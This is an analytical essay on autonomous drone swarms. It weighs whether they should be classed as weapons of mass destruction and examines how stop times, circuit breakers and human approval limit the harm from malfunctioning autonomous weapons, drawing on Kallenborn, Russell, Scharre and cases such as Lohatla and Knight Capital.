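Kallenborn concedes that swarms kill with ordinary explosives and guns, and that they are less lethal than traditional WMD. He ranks them with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear weapons, well below a bomb that destroys a city.

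### Russell's argument from labour

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries about how few people an attack would need. A small terrorist group can fly only a few remotely piloted drones at once, because each one needs a pilot. Russell argues in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that the same group could launch as many autonomous drones as it could obtain, since they need no pilots.

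He doesn't think autonomy makes much difference when there are only a few drones. A handful of home-made autonomous drones would pose about the same threat as a handful of piloted ones, and he expects either to raise the toll of the worst attacks on civilians from tens of casualties to hundreds. He predicts that large swarms would cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions.

His prediction of millions of casualties is much less well supported than his point about labour, and it depends on hardware he was forecasting. When he wrote, an autonomous drone had to be about half a metre across to carry its computer and battery. He expected specialised chips to shrink it to a few centimetres, so that a million would fit in a shipping container. He does not estimate how many of those drones would work, reach their targets or kill anyone, and his casualty figure includes injuries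 as well as deaths.

Russell's small group could attack on a mass scale only if software both flew the drones and decided whom they attacked. If the group had to approve each attack, that would still limit how many attacks it could carry out.

### Weapons that cannot discriminate and weapons that select

In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, a salesman presents tiny drones that recognise faces and claims that a $25 million order is enough to kill "half a city, the bad half". Drones later hunt down students whom someone has picked out from their social media profiles. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, praises the film for replacing Hollywood's conscious, malevolent machines with ordinary software that follows its instructions. The film's price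 and death toll are fictional and unsuitable as estimates.

Kallenborn fears drones that cannot tell people apart, but the drones in the film are extremely good at it. If recognition software improves, his reason for calling swarms WMD gets weaker and Russell's gets stronger.

Both fears can still be reasonable, because the same software could be far too inaccurate for a lawful attack but accurate enough for a massacre. To comply with the law of armed conflict, a weapon has to correctly handle cases such as wounded soldiers, armed farmers and fighters without uniforms. Someone who wants to wipe out a group needs only a rough match to some visible trait, because they don't mind killing others by mistake. Kallenborn himself warns that a government could use swarms for genocide, since ethnic markers are often visible.

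But the two fears don't support the same classification. He separates WMD from other weapons partly because WMD cannot spare anybody in the area. A swarm that picks out its victims has more in common with a death squad than with a nuclear bomb. People could have very good reasons to ban such a swarm without comparing it to WMD.

He is also less certain about accuracy in the 2020 study than in his shorter articles. In the study he expects autonomous swarms to be indiscriminate in the near term, citing a 2012 forecast by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. But he takes seriously the view of another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, that robots might one day do better than soldiers because they can wait before firing and do not panic. He also notes that accuracy depends on circumstances, since warships on the open sea are easier to recognise than soldiers in a village. In the shorter articles he describes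 swarms as "inherently" unable to discriminate, which is harder to defend.

### How many drones it would take

A simple formula makes the claims about scale easier to check:

deaths = drones launched × share arriving × deaths per arrival

A swarm's death toll is the number of drones launched, multiplied by the share that reach a target and the average number of deaths per arrival. Defences, breakdowns and bad weather reduce the share that arrive, and the average includes arriving drones that hit nobody. In a hypothetical example, if an attacker launches 10,000 drones, 25% arrive and each arrival kills 0.5 people on average, then 2,500 drones arrive and 1,250 people die, or one person for every eight drones launched.

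| Drones launched | Share arriving | Deaths per arrival | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 0.5 | 1,250 |
| 40,000 | 25% | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 560,000 | 25% | 0.5 | 70,000 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 1 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 125 |

On these inputs, matching the higher estimates for Halabja takes 40,000 drones. Matching the lowest estimate of civilian deaths at Hiroshima takes 560,000.

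The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles the deaths, but some can rise further than others. The share of drones that arrive cannot exceed 100%, which is four times the figure assumed here. Deaths per arrival could double if every drone that arrived killed one person, and could go higher in a crowd, but a small weapon can kill only so many people. Even if every drone arrived and killed one person, killing 70,000 people would take 70,000 drones. The number launched has no comparable limit, so it matters most for whether a swarm can reach the scale of a nuclear attack.

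Whether an attack fails depends mostly on the share of drones that reach their targets. If defenders stop all but 2.5% of the drones, deaths fall from 1,250 to 125, and the attacker would need 400,000 drones to kill 5,000 people.

The assumed eight drones per death may be too low. Ukraine's figures suggest that about 22 first-person-view drones are manufactured for every Russian soldier killed or seriously wounded. At that rate, 10,000 drones would kill or seriously wound about 450 people. But soldiers under constant drone attack are harder to hit than unprepared civilians, so an attack on a city could take more or fewer than eight drones per death.

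The formula also treats the inputs as independent, and they probably aren't. A bigger swarm could exhaust the defenders' ammunition, which would raise the share of drones that get through. People would run indoors after the first explosions, so later drones would kill fewer of them. Drones with identical software can also fail together, so an average of 25% might mean that a quarter of the drones get through in every attack, or that the whole swarm gets through in one attack out of four and fails in the rest.

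### Defences, failures and supply

One objection to the comparison is that people have many ways to stop a drone and almost none to stop a nuclear explosion. Kallenborn himself supplies much of the evidence for this. Researchers at Bard College counted 537 products on the market for countering aerial drones, and defenders can also use guns, nets, jamming and other drones. He concludes that swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent, because a government that relies on a threat needs to know the weapon will work.

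There is little evidence on how well these products work, and the number on sale is a poor measure of it. In January 2018, 13 crude drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia claimed to have stopped them all, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher. Kallenborn could not find independent confirmation. He also cites a model of eight drones attacking an American destroyer, in which about four would hit, but considerably fewer if the ship used available jamming equipment. Across these two cases, the share of drones reaching their targets could be anywhere from zero to about half, and both cases involve small attacks on defended military targets.

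Kallenborn replies that civilians would have little protection. A terrorist or a government bent on massacre also doesn't need the reliability that a deterrent requires. Autonomy removes the radio link to the operator, which jammers usually attack, but not the links between the drones. In a later chapter, *Swarming Drones*, Kallenborn still calls swarms new weapons of mass destruction but describes them as vulnerable to countermeasures against their information. An attacker could avoid that weakness by using drones that don't communicate, but they would lack the coordination that makes them a swarm.

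Manufacturing enough drones is not much of a barrier for a state at war, though it may be for a small group. The same chapter notes that swarms need a strong industrial base, but Ukraine already claims the capacity to make 8 million first-person-view drones a year. At that rate, it could make 40,000 in less than two days and 560,000 in under four weeks, although these are mostly piloted drones and autonomous ones would need more equipment. Storing half a million drones and launching them within a short time would be harder than making them. Launching them over several weeks would look more like the present war in Ukraine.

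A small group would struggle to buy, store and prepare tens of thousands of drones unnoticed. Russell accepts that hardware is the main constraint. He thinks nobody can stop the software from spreading, so he wants manufacturers of civilian drones to check their customers and build in kill switches, and intelligence services to watch for people stockpiling parts. His argument shows that a few people could operate a very large number of autonomous weapons, but not that they could obtain them. The largest attacks would most likely still need a government, or a supplier as capable as one.

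### No blast area, contamination or contagion

A nuclear weapon that detonates over its target kills everyone within a certain distance, and its fallout can harm people years later. Chemical agents may linger for days or weeks, and an infectious disease can spread to people who were nowhere near the attack. A drone kills only where it strikes, so a swarm has to make tens of thousands of successful strikes to kill 70,000 people. The killing ends when the drones are destroyed or run out of power.

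The practical differences are also large. Governments prepare for WMD with vaccines, protective suits, radiation detectors and cleanup plans, none of which would do much against drones.

Supporters of the WMD label can reply that the 1948 definition is based on comparable destructive effects, not on how weapons produce them. Nuclear and chemical weapons, for example, work by different mechanisms. Some attackers might prefer a weapon that leaves buildings standing, and the salesman in *Slaughterbots* boasts that his drones have made nuclear weapons obsolete. The reply is reasonably persuasive when swarms are compared with chemical weapons, whose worst single attacks have killed thousands, but not when they are compared with nuclear weapons. On the inputs above, a swarm would need hundreds of thousands of drones to match one successful nuclear delivery.

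A swarm makes many separate attacks over minutes or hours rather than destroying an area in one blast. An operator who still had a working override could therefore prevent the later attacks, whereas nobody can stop a nuclear explosion once it has started.

### Massacres with ordinary weapons

Killing large numbers of people has never been enough to make a weapon a WMD. Governments did not add machetes to the category after 1994, when killers in Rwanda armed mostly with machetes, clubs and guns murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. They also did not add incendiary bombs after American bombers dropped them on Tokyo in March 1945 and killed roughly 100,000 people in one night, about as many as died at Hiroshima.

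Kallenborn quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote about the bombing of Dresden and Tokyo that conventional bombing need not be so indiscriminate, whereas a WMD seems designed for indiscriminate use. That distinction explains why incendiaries are not classed as WMDs, but it doesn't clearly make swarms WMDs, because commanders could also choose to use a swarm only against warships at sea.

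Russell's point about labour gives a better answer. The organisers in Rwanda had to recruit, persuade or frighten a great many people into killing their neighbours. The raid on Tokyo took hundreds of bombers and several thousand airmen. In principle, any of these people could have refused, deserted or warned the victims. A leader with an autonomous swarm would need people to build and launch the drones, but nobody would have to face a victim or approve a particular death.

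A plan that needs thousands of willing participants can fail in ways that a plan needing fifty cannot, though this restraint is easy to overrate. Far too few people refused to take part in the Rwandan genocide, and the airmen sent to bomb Tokyo dropped their bombs.

### Whether the label helps

The term "weapon of mass destruction" becomes less informative as governments apply it to more things. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order designating illicit fentanyl and its main ingredients as weapons of mass destruction (DEA, *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, 2025). The order describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" (Beck, *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*, 2025). Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) warns that the order could enable militarised policing and abusive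 military action.

Critics had made a similar complaint about the Iraq War, arguing that the term "weapons of mass destruction" encouraged Americans to think of Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons as if they were nuclear. Kallenborn answers with a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17% of respondents favoured American military involvement in Syria, rising to 63% if Syria used chemical weapons on its own people. Because the question named chemical weapons, he infers that people react to the weapons themselves and that the broader term hadn't misled them.

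The poll is weaker evidence than he suggests. It did not include a version of the question with "weapons of mass destruction" in place of "chemical weapons", so it cannot show whether the broader term would have raised support even further. If naming the weapon is enough to alarm people, campaigners against swarms may not need the broader label.

Classifying swarms as WMD would have little direct legal effect. The Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty forbid states to place WMD on the ocean floor and in space, respectively. Neither treaty defines the term, so both would presumably cover swarms classified as WMD, but neither would prevent anyone from launching a swarm at a city. Viveros Álvarez accepts that the label might bring no immediate restriction, but hopes the stigma would deter governments and lead to a binding treaty.

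Kallenborn supports that hope with history. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear proliferation, while China, Russia and the United States have not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. But each treaty that all five joined covers one named kind of weapon, and governments may have found some of those weapons easier to give up. Kallenborn himself says chemical and biological weapons are less useful against soldiers with protective equipment. The war in Ukraine shows that armies find drones extremely useful, so governments may keep large swarms, as they have kept landmines, even if swarms are classed as weapons of mass destruction.

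## Estimating the harm done before a weapon can be stopped

The number of attacks an override can prevent depends on how fast the swarm's drones attack and how long people take to stop them.

### Damage potential

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how long the correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A bomber that crosses oceans with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets.

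Scharre compares four weapons for attacking radars, two real and two hypothetical. He supposes that they all have the same fault and mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

- The HARM is an American missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit only what comes within its narrow field of view. If it hits the wrong thing, the crew can stop firing HARMs.
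- The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target. It has one warhead and can make only one wrong attack, but its owner may be unable to recall other Harpies already in the air.
- A reusable drone that asks a person to approve each target might make one wrong attack before the person refuses the rest.
- The same drone without the approval step could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, possibly over thousands of miles.

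The targeting software is equally bad in all four, so its error rate alone doesn't determine how dangerous a weapon is. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one that people control, but he claims that it can do more damage when it fails.

Low error rates can also mislead. A commander might reasonably think a weapon safe if testers found that it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft. At that rate, however, American Patriot air-defence batteries would have attacked hundreds of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because they had millions of possible encounters with them. They shot down two, and Scharre credits the soldiers operating the batteries with regaining control before they shot down more. He thinks that a Patriot nobody could stop might have destroyed far more aircraft. This is plausible, though he considers the cause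 of one of the two incidents too rare to have happened again.

Scharre also wants armies to add up the potential damage from all weapons of the same type operating at once, because they share the same software flaws. For example, when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. The manufacturer's tests had not revealed the problem.

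A shared flaw causes simultaneous failures only if the weapons meet the condition that triggers it at about the same time, as the F-22s did because they were flying together. Drones spread along a front might fail one by one, giving their owner a chance to ground the others. Drones in a swarm are more likely to fail together, and an enemy who learned how to trigger the flaw could trigger it in many of them at once.

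### Perrow and the argument that accidents are inevitable

Better engineering would make such failures rarer. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* Scharre relies on, argued that it could never prevent them all in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and if the system is also tightly coupled, each failure leads to the next before people can step in. Perrow called accidents in these systems normal, meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely.

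His standard example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that showed its position. A pressure-release valve then opened and stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

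A swarm should be easier to deal with than the reactor at Three Mile Island in one way, because a supervisor doesn't need to know why the drones are attacking the wrong targets to stop them. The reactor's automatic safety system stopped the nuclear reaction within seconds, but the core was still hot and needed water, so the operators had to work out what was wrong. A swarm is harder to deal with in another way, because an enemy will look for flaws in the drones and try to exploit them, while nobody at Three Mile Island was trying to cause an accident.

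Perrow's critics reply that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations. They train their people thoroughly, assume that something will go wrong and study near misses. Scharre's example is the US Navy's submarine force, which lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, the USS *Scorpion*, which had not been certified under the programme.

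Better submarines may explain some of that improvement, but the record is still good evidence against fatalism about accidents. Knowing that an accident will happen "eventually" also doesn't help a commander much, because a commander needs to know whether to expect one next month or next century.

Scharre doubts that militaries could copy SUBSAFE for all autonomous weapons. The American submarine force is a small and unusual community, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones. Even nuclear weapons don't always receive that level of care. In 2007 an American bomber carried six of them between two air bases without its crew knowing, and nobody noticed until the next day.

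His doubts seem even more justified for cheap drones. Ukraine alone claims it can build millions a year, far more than the number of submarines any navy inspects. An army that buys autonomous drones on that scale should expect some to fail and plan to limit the damage.

### The four parts of stop time

The stop time, from the first wrong attack until the weapons cease attacking, has four parts:

1. **Noticing.** Someone realises that the weapons are attacking the wrong things. If the drones send back no video, the first sign may be a radio call from the people under attack.
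2. **Deciding.** Someone checks that it really is a mistake and chooses to stop the weapons. This can be a hard choice, because a ship's crew that switches off its gun over a suspected fault may leave the ship open to a missile.
3. **Transmitting.** The command travels to the weapons. On a working link this is usually very quick, but a drone that is out of contact receives nothing until the link returns.
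4. **Taking effect.** The weapons carry out the command. A diving drone needs time to pull up, and shells already in the air will land.

Suppose an operator takes 40 seconds to notice a problem and 30 to decide to stop the weapon, and the command takes five seconds to arrive and 15 to take effect. The stop time is then 90 seconds. If the operator is watching something else and takes five minutes and ten seconds to notice, the stop time becomes six minutes. A faster radio could save at most five seconds in either case, so an army that wants a shorter stop time should find out which part takes longest before buying equipment.

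The number of wrong attacks follows from a simple formula:

wrong attacks before the stop = attack rate × stop time

The supply of weapons or ammunition limits the number of attacks. Two hundred single-use drones can make at most 200 attacks. Suppose an armed robot makes four attacks a minute and has ammunition for 40. If it is stopped after six minutes, it will have made 24 attacks. Stopping it after 15 minutes would prevent none, because its ammunition would have run out after ten.

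### Two hundred drones

Suppose an army launches 200 single-use drones that would attack at a steady ten a minute for 20 minutes. The software has chosen the wrong targets, so every attack is a mistake. For simplicity, assume that all the drones work and the defenders stop none of them.

If a group of drones makes 10 attacks a minute, it will have made 15 attacks if a stop command takes effect on every drone after 90 seconds, and 60 if the command takes effect after six minutes.

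Now suppose the command reaches only 80% of the drones still flying, and the others carry on. If it is sent after 90 seconds, 185 drones are still in the air and it misses 37 of them, so the total is 15 + 37 = 52 attacks. If it is sent after six minutes, 140 are left and it misses 28, so the total is 60 + 28 = 88 attacks.

| Share of flying drones that the command reaches | Attacks if it takes effect at once | After 90 seconds | After 6 minutes |
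|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| 80% | 40 | 52 | 88 |
| 60% | 80 | 89 | 116 |
| 0% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The share of drones that a stop command reaches matters as much as its speed. If the command reaches 80% of the drones, cutting the stop time from six minutes to 90 seconds prevents 36 attacks. Keeping the stop time at 90 seconds and raising the reach to 100% prevents another 37. An instant command that missed a fifth of the drones would still leave 40 attacks, as many as one that reached them all but took four minutes.

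Getting the stop command to every drone also matters more when the command is sent early, because more drones are still flying and could miss it. An army that spends heavily on reacting quickly but neglects its communication links will lose much of the benefit.

These figures are numbers of attacks. If each arriving drone causes half a death on average, as assumed earlier for a swarm, 15 attacks would kill seven or eight people and 52 would kill 26.

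The example assumes favourable conditions for the operator, because the attacks are spread over 20 minutes. If the same 200 drones attacked over two minutes, a stop command after 90 seconds would come after 150 attacks, even if it reached every drone, and one after six minutes would prevent none. An attacker who wants to overwhelm defences has good reason to make the drones arrive together, which also leaves less time to correct a mistake.

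If each attack required approval, one operator who approved one attack a minute could authorise only one or two wrong attacks in 90 seconds. Ten operators could keep up with the original rate of ten a minute, but once one of them noticed the error and warned the others, they could all withhold approval. Drones that had lost contact would not attack, so poor communications would reduce the number of attacks instead of making them harder to stop.

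### The gun at Lohatla

Some weapons fire too fast for any operator to stop. On 12 October 2007, eight South African anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, at the Lohatla training centre. The gun on the far right jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells along the line. The burst killed nine soldiers and injured 15, according to defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota's *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007).

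Accounts disagree on how long this took. Lekota's published statement gives less than a second, while Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he told parliament it took one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. Guns of this type normally fire about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, so 15 to 20 shells would take roughly two seconds, and an eighth of a second is not credible.

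The first newspaper story, Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried in vain to stop it. If that were true, a working kill switch might have saved lives. But the minister's version implies that the burst was over before anyone could have understood what was happening.

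The cause is also disputed. A military board of inquiry found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that the board also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type and learned that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. The board and the police both ruled out software and negligence.

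Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air-defence upgrades, disagreed. Before the inquiry, he suspected the software and told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. After the finding, he told Engelbrecht there had been negligence, because the end-stops seemed to be missing. These physical barriers keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc, and he said they would also have disconnected its power. The government did not release the full report, so outsiders could not easily judge between him and the board. An opposition party was still demanding its release under a later defence minister, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

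This accident is poor evidence about autonomous weapons, though writers about killer robots often mention it. The crews had set the guns to manual, and nobody has shown that software chose a target. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reported that an editor at the defence publisher Jane's told New Scientist it was "not a robot gone out of control".

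The accident is better evidence about stopping a weapon. When a burst lasts two seconds or less, only a safeguard already in place, such as an end-stop, is useful. The ten guns with sheared pins also show that identical weapons can share mechanical faults as well as software faults.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital had much longer to react and still failed to do so in time. On 1 August 2012, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, its software made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 90,000 a minute. The firm lost over $460 million. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains what happened.

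Knight stopped using one of its trading functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed trades and determined when the function stopped, but did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old code, which kept trading because it no longer registered that the orders were complete.

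From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Most of Knight's delay therefore came after people had noticed the problem. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old code there too and increased the rate of bad trades. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. At the day's average rate, Knight would have made about 440,000 trades instead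 of 4 million if it had disconnected the system after five minutes.

The case partly supports Scharre's warning about identical software. The fault began because one server differed from the other seven, and identical software on all eight would have prevented it. But once the technicians made the other seven match the faulty one, all eight failed in the same way.

Knight's failure is an imperfect comparison for weapons. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, although at a heavy loss, but nobody can undo a death. Its technicians could also reach every server, with no enemy jamming their commands. However, software can easily repeat a trade millions of times, and Knight had accidentally disabled the counter that limited its trades. A single-use drone can explode only once, even if its software malfunctions.

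### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far, so they don't rely only on people noticing a problem. According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and it stops again at 13%. Neither halt applies late in the afternoon. An even larger fall ends trading for the day.

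Another rule, described in the US government investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers*, pauses trading in single stocks. Each stock has a permitted price band around its average over the previous five minutes. Trading pauses if the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds.

In May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes in what traders call the flash crash. An early official report blamed one program for selling in 20 minutes what would normally take several hours to sell, and high-speed trading programs for reacting to it. Other researchers dispute that account, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre thinks automated trading at least made the crash worse. The SEC began testing circuit breakers for single stocks in June 2010, according to its *Investor Bulletin*.

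A circuit breaker trips automatically at a threshold chosen in advance, so stopping does not have to wait for someone to notice a problem and decide to act. The pause gives people time to find and repair the fault, which the breaker does not do itself. Exchanges can use breakers often because a short pause does little harm. On one day in August 2015, breakers tripped more than 1,000 times.

Trading circuit breakers work partly because an exchange can refuse everyone's trades at once. Scharre notes that nobody in a war can call a time-out for both sides. Each army can halt only its own weapons, and an army that halts alone lets its opponent attack without return fire from those weapons. The winning side has no reason to agree to a pause.

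An army might explain that its drones had malfunctioned and ask the enemy not to retaliate, but the enemy would have little reason to believe it. Scharre describes a similar problem in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American nuclear missiles. Soviet officers could have asked Washington over the hotline whether the launch was real, but they would have learned nothing from a denial, because Washington would also have denied a real attack.

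An army can still build circuit breakers into its own weapons. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker, because a mistake in one attack does not automatically lead to the next. A looser version would pause a swarm after a set number of attacks until someone confirms that it should continue. If the 200 drones paused after ten attacks, they would make ten wrong attacks instead of 15 or 60, however slowly the operator reacted. But the drones would have to keep a shared count, which jamming could disrupt, and an enemy who learned the limit could trigger the pause with ten cheap decoys.

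## Deciding where the human decision sits

An army can have a person approve every attack, have a person watch and veto attacks, or set limits before launch and then let the weapon operate unsupervised. It can also make a swarm pause after, for example, ten attacks, so that it can make at most ten mistakes before someone has to review it. This choice determines which mistakes people can prevent and how much time and staff they need.

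### What each position prevents and costs

If a person must approve each attack, they can prevent even the first wrong one, provided they can see the mistake. However, this delays every attack and requires an operator for each decision and a communication link that works at that moment. If jamming cuts the link, the army can't carry out any attacks, including the correct ones.

Supervised autonomy removes the delay, but the supervisor may be too late to prevent the first wrong attack unless the weapon displays its chosen target and waits a few seconds for a veto.

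Supervision doesn't necessarily save staff. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people it takes to run robots safely:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is something the vehicle carries, such as a camera or a gun, and the extra person is a safety officer. One robot with one gun needs three people. The swarm of 200 drones in the earlier example would need 401 if each drone carried one payload. An army would instead give each supervisor many drones to watch, and Murphy and Burke warn that errors may go unnoticed when there are too few people.

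Limits set in advance need neither an operator nor a communications link during the flight. If the software works, they prevent attacks outside the permitted area, time and type of target, but nobody can correct a mistake made within those limits. Most of the work comes before launch, when staff have to find out what is in the area. Narrow limits also prevent the weapon from attacking some real targets.

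Senior American officials have argued that human approval is becoming too slow. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North America's air defences, told senators that the armed forces had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to work "at the speed of relevance". Four years later Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes both. Their argument is convincing for an incoming missile, but less so for a parked truck that will still be there in two minutes.

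### How approval caps the number of attacks

The most attacks that a group of operators can permit in an hour is:

attacks per hour = operators × 3,600 ÷ seconds per decision

| Operators | 2 minutes per decision | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 1,800 | 7,200 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| 200 | 6,000 | 36,000 | 144,000 |

Fifty operators who take two minutes over each decision can permit 1,500 attacks an hour. If they take 20 seconds, they can permit 9,000. These are upper limits, since operators also refuse some attacks and need breaks. Filling fifty seats around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 150 people, not counting cover for leave.

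The cap matters most for very large attacks. On the inputs used earlier, a swarm that killed 70,000 people would need 140,000 drones to reach their targets. If each drone's strike needed approval, fifty operators would take about 93 hours at two minutes per decision, less than 16 hours at 20 seconds, and less than four hours at five seconds.

Hurried approval therefore does little to limit the number of attacks. It does slightly more to limit who can carry them out, because the attacker still needs fifty people who will each approve 2,800 attacks.

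Operators who hurry also miss a larger share of the software's mistakes. Suppose 5% of the targets the software proposes are wrong. Careful operators review 1,500 proposals in an hour, 75 of them wrong, and catch 80% of the errors, so 15 wrong attacks go ahead. Hurried operators review 9,000 proposals in the same time, 450 of them wrong, and catch only 20%, so 360 go ahead. Six times as many proposals lead to 24 times as many wrong attacks. These error rates are invented, and experiments on operators give a better idea of how much people miss, but any fall in the share of errors caught multiplies the effect of the higher volume.

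An army with too few operators can easily get around the cap by giving them less time for each decision. Approving a thousand attacks in ten minutes would take 200 operators at two minutes per decision, but only 34 at 20 seconds. In both cases, the army could truthfully say that a human had approved every attack. A rule meant to limit the scale of attacks would also have to limit how many decisions each operator may make in an hour.

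Another way around the cap is to let one approval cover several attacks. If each approval covers ten, the fifty careful operators can permit 15,000 attacks an hour instead of 1,500. The number of attacks permitted therefore depends as much on what counts as one attack as on how long the operator thinks about it.

### Which tasks suit which position

**Missile defence** is the best case for supervised autonomy. If a ship first detects four missiles 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, they will arrive in 50 seconds. One operator who took 20 seconds to approve each shot would need 80. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (2014) that armed forces use automatic modes so that simultaneous threats don't overwhelm a ship or base. Horowitz and Scharre report in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that at least 30 countries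 have such defences. People control these systems by setting the rules for firing, deciding when to switch them on and watching in case they have to switch them off.

Few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile, which makes the risk of automatic fire easier to accept. But Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, so some risk remains. A crew can reasonably leave the automatic mode off until it expects an attack.

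**Fixed sites** such as bridges and bunkers are the easiest targets to approve one by one, because they don't move. Horowitz and Scharre describe how lawyers, staff officers and commanders can study such a target before a pilot takes off. An army can do the same before launching a drone, and jamming the drone later doesn't undo their decision. An abort command is still useful because a bus could drive onto the bridge after they approve the attack.

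**Hunting vehicles** is harder, because the commander doesn't know in advance which vehicles the weapon will find. Some munitions already do this on a small scale. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, describes sensor-fused weapons, which search an area for a signal such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine and hit the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus could also match. The small area and short search limit the risk, because a commander can know what else is there.

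Limits set in advance can therefore be enough in an empty desert, but on a road with civilian traffic, a person should approve each attack on a vehicle. This can work despite jamming, because automatic terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack that an operator has already approved.

The case for requiring human approval of each attack is strongest when the weapon is **attacking people**. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands gains legal protection, so a person's legal status can change faster than a tank's. Boulanin and colleagues warn that target profiles are especially risky where legal protection can change quickly, and they find weapons that target people particularly troubling ethically. A fence and warning signs around a sentry gun would keep most civilians away, but a lost child could still climb the fence.

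Soldiers who storm a building also have only a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian, and they make terrible mistakes. A remote operator has less reason to rush because they are usually not in danger, and if the weapon waits for their answer, the worst result is that the target escapes.

### What makes control meaningful

A person described as "in the loop" may not really decide anything. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares a weapon to a car with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, but only on the loop for keeping a distance from the car in front. He also objects that "in the loop" sets no minimum for how well the human has to do the job.

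Campaigners, officials and philosophers have tried to set that minimum, which they call meaningful human control. It requires people to have real, not just formal, control over the use of force. They broadly agree that someone who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, and knows nothing else about the attack, does not have that control.

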